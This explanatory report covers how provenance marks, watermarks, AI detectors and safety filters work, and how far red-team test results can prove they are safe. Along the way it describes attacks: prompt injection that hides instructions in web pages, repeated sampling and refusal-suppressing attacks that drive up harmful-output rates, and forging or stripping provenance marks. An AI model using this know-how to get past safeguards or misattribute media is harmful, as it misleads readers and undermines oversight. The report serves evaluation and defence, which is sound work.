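# Red-teaming content provenance and safety controls: methods, reporting and accountability

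## What provenance marks, detectors and safety filters are meant to do

Content provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and how people or software changed it. Camera makers, news organisations and AI companies attach it to images, audio and video so that people can later check a file's origin. They do this mainly with signed metadata stored with the file, watermarks hidden in the content, and fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the content and looked up in a registry of known items. AI detectors use the content alone, without any planted mark, to estimate whether AI made it. Safety filters act earlier, in and around the AI model, to stop harmful output before it exists or before anyone sees it.

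### One image, from prompt to screen

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, the request first goes through safety filters. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests. Services of this kind can also run separate classifiers, which sort text or images into allowed and disallowed, on the prompt and the finished picture. These filters are unlikely to block a picture of a flooded street.

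Next, the service marks the picture. According to OpenAI's help page on provenance, images from ChatGPT and OpenAI's API carry two signals. One is a C2PA manifest, a cryptographically signed record of origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body with more than 300 participants, publishes the format, which is known publicly as Content Credentials. The other signal is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. A watermark changes the pixels, so the service has to add it before signing if the signed record is to match the final file.

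The user then crops the picture and posts it. The platform compresses it and makes smaller copies, and a reader sees one of these, or a screenshot of one. An app that supports C2PA may show a badge. The reader can also try an AI detector or upload the copy to a checking tool, such as OpenAI's public one, which looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks linked to OpenAI's own products. The picture still looks much the same, but the file has changed, and this affects each control differently.

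### How a manifest is bound to a file

The binding uses a hash function, which turns any string of bytes into a short value. In practice, changing even one byte changes that value. The binding also uses a digital signature, which the signer produces with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

A manifest has three parts: assertions, a claim and a claim signature (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file. Two are compulsory: a list of actions that the signer says took place, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding, which holds a hash of the file. The claim gathers the assertions, with a hash of each, and the claim signature covers the claim.

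The hashes and the signature form a chain. If x is the bytes that the hard binding covers and H is the hash function, the hard binding contains H(x), the claim contains a hash of the hard binding, and the signature covers the claim. If someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the stored H(x). If they replace the stored H(x) with a new one, the hash in the claim no longer matches the hard binding. If they also update the claim, the signature fails, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one under that signer's name.

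A C2PA signature makes the signer responsible for only some of the information in a file. The specification separates "created" assertions, which count as the signer's own, from "gathered" ones, which came from outside the signing software, such as text a person typed in. The signer is also not responsible for a location in the file's ordinary camera metadata, even if the hash protects it from later changes, unless the signer repeats it in a created assertion.

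Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, break the check into steps. The checking software looks for a signed manifest, verifies the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a trust list. The certificate is a document in which a recognised authority vouches for a key, and is the same type that secures websites. The software then computes the file's hash again and compares it with the stored one. The specification defines three levels of manifest. A "well-formed" manifest follows the rules of the format. A "valid" one is also unaltered, with a good signature and a certificate that has not been revoked. A "trusted" one also has a signer whose credential the checking software accepts. A signer the software does not recognise can therefore produce a valid manifest, so a display that shows "valid" without "trusted" gives the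 reader little information.

The binding is strict enough to reveal tampering, but this also makes it fragile. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) points out that re-encoding, resizing, screenshots and platform uploads all strip or invalidate manifests. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest, while a recompressed copy may keep the old manifest, whose hash no longer matches. That mismatch looks the same whether the cause was mild compression or a swapped face. Editing tools that support the standard avoid the problem by signing a new manifest that records the change and keeps the earlier history as an "ingredient", but many platforms and tools do not do this.

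### Getting a lost manifest back

C2PA's remedy for a picture that has lost its manifest is the soft binding, a watermark or fingerprint that software can use to find the manifest. The software reads an identifier from the watermark or computes the fingerprint, then sends the result to a look-up service, which returns the manifest. This works only if someone has stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 53 methods on C2PA's list of soft-binding algorithms in September 2026, 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints.

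The recovered manifest describes the original file. Its hash matches only the original bytes, so a cropped copy of the flooded street photo will fail the comparison even after a perfect recovery. The software has found the picture's probable source but cannot verify anything that happened since. The specification therefore forbids using a soft binding as a hard one, and Young and colleagues give a recovered manifest their highest confidence only where the hash also matches.

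### Watermarks and the two kinds of error

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark that Google had by then put on more than ten billion images and video frames. The scheme uses two trained programs. The encoder f takes a finished picture x and returns a marked version f(x), keeping the visible difference between the two below a small limit. The decoder g computes a score from the picture being checked, without access to the original, and reports a watermark if the score exceeds a threshold κ. Because the encoder works on the finished picture, the same scheme can mark the output of any image generator.

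A decoder of this kind can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an unmarked picture that it reports as marked. A false negative is a marked picture that it misses. The rates follow directly:

- false positive rate = the share of unmarked pictures that score above κ
- true positive rate = the share of marked pictures that score above κ
- false negative rate = 1 − true positive rate

Raising the threshold κ makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common, so neither rate means much without the other. Gowal and colleagues first fix the false positive rate, at 0.1 per cent in their main comparison, and then measure how many marked pictures the decoder still detects after various changes. They require a single threshold for all those changes, because a deployed decoder has no record of how a file was changed and so cannot adjust the threshold to suit.

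OpenAI's figures for its text watermark, a pattern in the model's choice of words, show how much marked text a detector can miss when its false positive rate is kept low. At a rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the watermark in 69.0 per cent of marked test passages in Spanish, the best of 24 languages, and in 42.2 per cent of those in Romanian, the worst. The company could then strengthen the signal for the weaker languages. There is more room to hide a watermark in an image, but designers face a similar trade-off. A stronger mark survives more handling and can carry more information, but it is easier to see.

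### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting does not alter the image. One classic method, pHash, measures how strongly a set of coarse light-and-dark patterns appears in an image and records one bit for each pattern, showing whether its strength is above or below the median. The resulting string changes little when someone compresses or resizes the image. To identify a copy, the software computes the copy's string and searches the registry for one that differs in only a few places.

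A news agency can fingerprint its whole archive, including photographs it published decades ago, because nothing has to be embedded in a picture beforehand. The risk of a false match grows with the registry, since each look-up compares one picture with all the registered ones and any comparison can produce a match by chance. Kazempourradi and colleagues put the tolerable rate for a service with millions of items at one false match in ten million comparisons, or lower. Even at one in ten million, a search through ten million items would produce one false match on average. A false match does more harm than a missed one because it attaches someone else's history to the picture. Both C2PA and Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person check fingerprint matches before anyone relies on them.

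### What the reader can conclude

If the reader's copy of the flooded-street file still has its manifest and every check succeeds, the reader knows who signed it and that nobody has changed the protected parts since, but not whether the street ever flooded. C2PA's own explainer states that provenance information alone cannot show that content is true, accurate or factual. A signer can make a false statement and sign it, and someone can add a manifest to an old file years later. An authentic flood photograph with valid credentials can also appear with a caption that names the wrong city.

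A watermark supports an even narrower conclusion. If OpenAI's tool finds one, an OpenAI product probably processed the picture, but the result does not show who made the picture or how much of it the model made. Someone who uploads a real photograph for a small repair may get back a file with the same signals as a fully generated image. A fingerprint match shows that the picture closely resembles a registered item, but the registry entry may be wrong.

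If a check finds no provenance mark, we can conclude almost nothing from that. OpenAI lists several innocent explanations: the picture may predate the marks or come from an unsupported model, an upload may have stripped the metadata, or compression and cropping may have damaged the watermark. Its tool also does not look for other companies' pictures, and people can run openly available models that add no mark. A missing mark therefore does not show that a person made the picture. A missing manifest is also no reason to suspect a photograph, since most cameras and apps have never written one. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, then gives its reasons.

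AI detectors are one of the few options for checking output that carries no provenance mark, because they need no cooperation from whoever made it. For the same reason, they have no record of its origin to consult. A detector is a classifier trained on human-made and AI-made examples to pick up statistical traces that generators leave behind. It gives a verdict on each new item, often with a confidence score. Gowal and colleagues stress that even a perfect detector would not establish provenance, because knowing that AI made an item does not show which system made it, when, or from what source material. Real detectors also flag some human work as synthetic and pass some synthetic work as human. How far to believe a flag depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of AI-made items among everything checked.

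### Controls under pressure

Safety filters also produce false positives, such as blocking a nurse's question about a dangerous dose, and false negatives, such as letting a harmful answer through. The layers of filtering fail separately because a trained refusal depends on how the model interprets the request, a prompt classifier processes only what the user wrote, and an output classifier processes only what the model produced. Like provenance controls, filters have to withstand people who try to defeat them, and a low error rate in everyday traffic is poor evidence that they can.

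For provenance controls, routine processing means the changes that ordinary use makes to a file, such as compression, resizing, screenshots and platform uploads. These changes need not involve any intent to deceive. Gowal and colleagues distinguish routine processing from an attack mathematically. They define robustness to routine processing as how often, on average, the decoder still finds the mark after a change drawn at random from those that people commonly make. Security concerns the worst case, which is whether an opponent can choose any change that defeats the decoder and leaves the picture usable. A watermark can do very well on average and still do badly in the worst case. Gowal and colleagues regard perfect security as impossible and aim to make important attacks difficult and expensive.

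Red teaming means testing a control by trying to make it fail, as an adversary or a careless user might. It needs a threat model, which states who might defeat the control and with what skill, access and aim. Access often matters most. An opponent who can query a watermark decoder without limit learns something from every answer, so Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before companies open such decoders to the public. Skill matters too. Young and colleagues expect advanced opponents, such as state agencies, to be able to undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

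Young and colleagues sort attacks on provenance into three kinds by what the attacker gains, including misattribution and removal. In misattribution, the attacker adds or alters a manifest or watermark, or changes the content so that its fingerprint changes, and the checking tool produces a wrong result. The picture may then appear to come from someone who had no part in it, or an authentic photograph may appear synthetic, or the reverse. The attacker may want to damage a reputation or spread disinformation. In removal, the attacker strips the signal, either to use the picture without restrictions or to leave people unsure where it came from. Readers cannot tell the resulting file from one that lost its marks through routine processing.

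The remaining kind of attack, denial of service, targets the checking service. The attacker uses altered manifests, watermarks or content to overload it or make it unavailable, perhaps just before releasing a false story that will have its effect within hours. The marks in the pictures may stay intact, so a test that only measures how often a decoder finds them would not reveal the attack.

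## What a test result can and cannot prove

A test of a watermark, an AI detector or a safety filter usually yields the number of trials, n, and the number of trials in which the control failed, k. Vendors like to publish results where k is zero. Such a result puts an upper limit on how often the control can fail, but it doesn't prove that the control works, and the limit is high when n is small.

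### No failures in n trials

Suppose a team sends a chatbot 299 hostile prompts and gets no harmful answer. Let p be the true failure rate, which is the chance that any one trial ends in failure. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

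(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A tester needs at least 299 trials with no failures to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, because after 298 the upper limit on the failure rate is still just over 1 per cent.

When more than about 30 trials produce no failures, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate, where n is the number of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut, which they credit to Hanley, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when surgeons were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations. Rarer failures take more trials to rule out. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Kazempourradi and colleagues' tolerable false-match rate for a large fingerprint registry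 is one in ten million comparisons, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 30 million comparisons without a false match.

Anyone can apply the formula when a vendor reports no failures. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5 resisted every prompt injection attack in 129 browser scenarios. These attacks hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Even if the scenarios were independent, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.3 per cent on the failure rate. An agent could fail on more than 20 of a thousand such pages without contradicting the result.

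Some papers use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent at each end instead of 5 per cent at one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this, and its version of the formula gives a limit of 1.2 per cent for 299 clean trials. A report should therefore state whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided.

The limit is easy to misread as a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To calculate that probability, a tester needs a prior, a belief about the rate from before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice after a zero count, and recommends using whatever real information exists. It also warns that using cautious limits in later decisions can backfire. One reason, given in *Estimating Risk when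 Zero Events have been Observed*, is that combining limits compounds their pessimism. For ten kinds of harm with 299 clean trials each, adding the limits suggests a total harm rate of 10 per cent, but if every rate were at its limit, the chance of all ten sets of trials being clean would be about one in ten trillion.

The limit also covers only trials like those in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction for question-and-answer benchmarks. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and each needs its own calculation. An attacker's attempts may fall outside even that wider set. For 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection, the formula gives a limit of 0.05 per cent. Commenting on those attempts, the programmer Willison (2026) still saw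 no guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail.

### When the trials are related

Test prompts are rarely independent. People build prompt sets by rewording a modest number of templates, and testers often send the same prompt several times. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next, so each extra wording adds less information than a new request would. In the extreme case, where every wording of a template always gets the same result, 300 prompts made from 30 templates provide only as much information as 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

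Statisticians describe the loss with a design effect. If m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones, then

- design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
- effective number of trials = n / design effect

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, reports that its 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts amount to an effective sample of about 1,716. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, which gave a design effect of 5.15. The published confidence intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow, although the main effects kept their direction when the analysis allowed for clustering.

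Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the effective number is an approximation, so testers should not put it into the exact formula for the limit. They should instead use a model that represents the clustering directly. After a clean run, testers also cannot estimate ρ from the data, because every result is the same. They have to take it from an earlier test or assume a high value.

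Kaur also shows how the choice of unit can hide the figure a user would want to know. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but counted prompts rather than responses. From this count, a reader can estimate the share of prompts that produce such a response, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent, but not the share of responses that were harmful.

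### How far a result can move a belief

The upper limit describes one system in isolation. Kaur asks a different question: how much should a test result change someone's mind about whether a system is risky? The answer compares two hypotheses, one in which harm occurs at an elevated rate p_u and one in which it occurs at an acceptable rate p_s. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean run of n independent trials it is

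Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the odds that the system is risky by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can move the odds under a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a result with no failures, and rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise that ceiling.

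Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Suppose the risky system would fail on 0.1 per cent of such prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05 per cent. The risky system would then pass all 520 prompts 59 per cent of the time and the acceptable one 77 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.77. After a run with no failures, someone who began at even odds would put the chance of a risky system at 44 per cent. One failure would give a ratio of 1.54 and raise the chance to 61 per cent, so neither result comes close to establishing which kind of system was tested.

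The same 520 prompts can provide much stronger evidence about a common harm. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean run has a ratio of 0.07 and shifts the odds about fourteenfold towards safety. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who regard safety benchmarks as close to worthless. The shift needed to justify release depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01 or lower.

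For very rare harms, testing requires an impractical number of trials. Suppose testers can run 100,000 independent trials to judge whether a harm occurs at a given rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014 per cent, observing no harm in any trial cannot even halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. In that range, Kaur wants the field to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to rely on other kinds of evidence.

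### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur also calculates when a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure. If the acceptable failure rate is half the elevated one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.69/n, or 0.13 per cent for 520 prompts. The test with no failures is stronger evidence only above that rate. At 1 per cent, Kaur calculates that it provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale.

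That comparison needs care because, at 1 per cent, no failures and a single failure both favour the safer system. A system that fails on 1 per cent of prompts should produce about five failures in 520, and one that fails on 0.5 per cent should produce between two and three. A single failure is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower one. Kaur notes that this happens when the higher rate is above 0.27 per cent. The higher rate must therefore be in the narrow range between 0.13 and 0.27 per cent for a single failure to count against the system and for a result with no failures to outweigh it.

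How much a failure proves also depends heavily on the failure rate chosen as acceptable. If that rate is half the elevated one, a single failure can at most double the odds that the system is risky. If it is zero, one genuine failure refutes the hypothesis that the system's rate is acceptable. A test with no failures is much less sensitive to the choice. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1 per cent, such a result would multiply the odds that the system is risky by 0.77 if the acceptable rate were half the elevated one, and by 0.59 if it were zero.

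One failure that testers can reproduce is enough to show that a control can fail in that way, though not how often it does. No number of passed tests can rule that kind of failure out.

### Attacks that succeed against everything

Red teams do more than run fixed lists of prompts, and Kaur extends the calculation to any procedure that tries to make a system fail. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. If the procedure fails in all n independent runs, the ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

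Suppose an expert's campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign then raises the odds that a system is safe by a factor of nine. If unsafe systems fail on 0.1 per cent of a fixed benchmark's prompts and safe ones on 0.05 per cent, the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. If the campaign instead succeeds 90 per cent of the time against safe and unsafe systems alike, neither its success nor its failure is evidence about whether the system is safe. A high attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have defeated a control, is therefore a poor measure of how much a test can show. These percentages are Kaur's hypothetical examples.

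To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they already know to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Testers also have to count an expert's campaign of 100 probes as one trial if each probe is adapted to the last reply.

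### Testing the assumptions

Kaur's limits on rare harms apply when testers can only draw independent answers from the system and count the bad ones. Testers with access to the model's weights can need far fewer answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) builds a deliberately less safe version of a model, draws answers from it, and weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the less safe version. This technique, called importance sampling, estimated harm rates of around one in 10,000 for a given prompt from 500 answers, and it matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

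For a single prompt, Nazeri and colleagues instead search the tree of possible answers for harmful branches and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The sum is a proven lower bound on the true harm rate, but the method gives no upper bound. Both methods help a developer more than an outside tester who can only send prompts. Neither overturns Kaur's result. Kaur states that doing so would take a method whose required effort grows more slowly than 1/p as harm becomes rarer, and a tenfold or twentyfold reduction in effort does not establish that.

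The assumption of a single harm rate is also weak. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28 per cent under the most harmful rewording. Kaur accepts that a harm rate applies to a particular combination of model, prompts, scoring rule and sampling method. A clean result on one set of wordings therefore does not establish a limit on the rate for another without a further argument linking the two.

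Kaur tried to measure how far test prompts differ from real ones by comparing two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the test sets were at least three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the collection mostly records ordinary use, so this result does not show whether the test sets resemble real attacks.

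### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and calculated each one's chance of detecting a halving of the harm rate between two models. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, the chance ranged from 14.9 per cent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3 per cent for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench had a 22.6 per cent chance. Reaching the customary 80 per cent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. At a harm rate of 8 per cent, half of the suites were large enough.

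Setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate is easier than comparing the rates of two models. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1 per cent after a run with no failures. None is large enough to rule out 0.1 per cent. A model with that rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59.4 per cent of the time.

Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to all eight suites, so the audit measures only the size of the suites. The suites also test different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests, used to find models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the broad arithmetic result that suites of this size can support claims about common harms but not about rare ones.

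### When two success rates are comparable

Many safety claims depend on comparing attack success rates, for example to show that a new model resists attacks better than an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such comparisons.

Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues define each quantity through a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which attack goals are of interest and what conditions the attacker works under. They compare a mismatch to judging two medical treatments by the two-year survival rate of one and the three-year rate of the other. The second condition is measurement validity, which means the test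 prompts and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded) must measure what the threat model describes.

Their main example of incoherence comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack succeeded on 89 per cent of prompts, against 31 per cent for GCG, an established attack that adds machine-optimised text to a prompt. Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses to each prompt for their own attack and kept the one that scored as most harmful, but they drew only one response for GCG. A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of success per response has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the two figures do not show which attack is better.

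Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment with 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20 per cent, except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. In another experiment, they drew 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified prompts and got at least one success on 83 per cent of them. The best attack in an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues scored 88 per cent on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but developers of new attacks clearly need to beat repeated sampling of unmodified prompts before claiming an advance.

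### What repetition does to the number

If each try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 1 per cent per try, this gives 63 per cent over 100 tries. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, plots such curves for success rates of 1, 3 and 5 per cent but labels them hypothetical, because near-duplicate tries and attacks that adapt to earlier replies produce different curves.

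An average attack success rate of 1 per cent can lead to very different outcomes when attempts are repeated. If every prompt has a 1 per cent chance of success on each try, 100 tries per prompt will defeat the control on about 63 per cent of prompts. If one prompt in 100 always works and the others never do, repeated tries will still defeat it on only 1 per cent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by giving each harmful request its own chance of success, drawn from a distribution.

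Real results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rate would have been about 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The single-attempt rate alone would have badly understated the risk of a long attack, but extrapolating from it as if attempts were independent would have overstated that risk.

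The setting can matter as much as the number of tries. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 per cent.

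Testers can also change the reported success rate by changing the counting rule. Most count a request as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if every attempt works, to measure how reliable an attack is. If each of ten independent attempts has a 50 per cent chance of working, the first rule gives a success rate of 99.9 per cent and the second gives 0.1 per cent.

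Repeated sampling also multiplies the judge's mistakes. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests without using any attack. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one answer that an automated judge flagged as harmful rose from 1.6 per cent with one answer to 74 per cent with 10,000. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The rise is probably partly real, but its size depends on a false positive rate far smaller than most studies could measure.

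### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Even with the same counting rule, two systems can get different scores because the judge makes different mistakes on each. If α is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. On the first system, the judge catches 76 per cent of real successes and counts 16 per cent of failures as successes. On the second, it catches 90 per cent of real successes and counts 30 per cent of failures as successes. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

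Test prompts can also be invalid. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts meant to break AI companies' rules on political activity, and reported attack success rates above 80 per cent in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the prompts against OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly asked for something prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model could therefore answer most of them without clearly breaking the policy.

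### Eight judges, the same answers

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see how their authors decided what was harmful. Only five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on an earlier definition or left the decision to an existing model. Nevertheless, 66 of the papers included attack success rates.

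To find out how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges score the same 2,080 answers. They got the answers by attacking two models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the 520 AdvBench requests, using GCG and a second attack that suppresses refusals inside the model. The first author labelled the 1,040 GCG answers by hand and counted 48 successes.

| Judge (GCG answers only) | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Human-labelled successes missed | Successes added |
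|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
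| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Attack success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, and two automated judges ranked the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, and that difference was statistically significant. Human labels showed little difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier had missed many successful requests for misinformation, while OpenAI Moderation had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

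A plausible total can also hide many wrong decisions. The GPT-4o judge with a 1–5 scale and no stated criteria found as many successes as the human did, but it missed 16 of the human's and counted 16 that the human had not. Its total also depended on which scores Wan and colleagues counted as successes. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6 per cent, and counting only the top score gave 1.3 per cent.

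Some judges disagreed because their criteria for harm differed. The list of refusal phrases counts any answer without one as a successful attack, even an obvious joke, whereas Wan and colleagues' own rule for fake news required content that could plausibly cause harm. Large differences remained whichever judge was used, with all eight scoring the refusal-suppressing attack 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG. A gap of two or three points between models is much less reliable.

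One person produced all of Wan and colleagues' human labels, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. The experiment used English prompts and two now-old models, and the instructions for Llama Guard 3 left out its official list of hazards. The review covers academic papers found in a June 2025 search and may miss industry reports and work that does not use the term "red teaming".

All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 GCG answers and accepted ten, so they disagreed only on the remaining 112. This helps explain why automated judges did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares them with more than 6,000 human labels and finds them close to chance. For one judge and one model, the chance that the judge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was between 48 and 64 per cent, depending on the attack. The human labellers saw only answers that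 another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the easy refusals were missing. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, not to a typical batch of answers. The exact figures also need caution because the paper gives two different totals for its labels and the wrong percentages for its counts of harmful and harmless answers.

Those difficult cases still determine which attack looks best. An attack that produces thousands of answers and stops at the first one flagged gives the judge thousands of chances to flag one by mistake. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, such an attack had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

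Asking the same judge again does little to fix this. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Adding other judges does not reliably fix it either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request, but the human labels contradicted them.

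Wan and colleagues recommend that testers state what they count as harm, check the judge against a small set of human labels and consider reporting results from more than one judge. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also wanted judges tested on the task at hand before anyone relied on them, and complained that this scrutiny is missing.

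## Security analyses of provenance standards

Running 299 files through a checking tool shows how it handles those files, and the tester has to infer how it handles others. Examining the specification can sometimes settle a point for every file. If the specification allows a bad outcome, software that follows it perfectly can still produce that outcome, however many test files pass. But reading the specification does not show how often the outcome happens or whether a particular product follows the specification.

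### Analysing the rules before the files

Formal analysis is the strictest way to examine a specification. Researchers model the system as a set of roles and the messages each role sends and accepts. For C2PA, the main roles are the claim generator (the camera or program that creates and signs a manifest), the validator that checks the manifest, and a time-stamping authority that certifies when the signature existed. The researchers then add an attacker who can read, block, copy and recombine messages but cannot break the cryptography. Software searches every essentially different way the roles and the attacker could interact. Any interaction that violates a security requirement reveals a flaw in the design. If the search finishes without finding one, the researchers have proved that the model meets those requirements, but the proof does not cover anything the model leaves out.

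If researchers find a structural weakness in a standard early, the maintainers can fix it before anyone builds it into products, according to *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, a project page from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). The first formal analysis of C2PA appeared in 2026, more than four years after the coalition published version 1.0 in December 2021. In September 2025, C2PA wrote that it had not itself requested any independent review of its specifications, but that it knew of two public ones, from NIST and from the US National Security Agency (NSA) with partner agencies.

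### A date that anyone can replace

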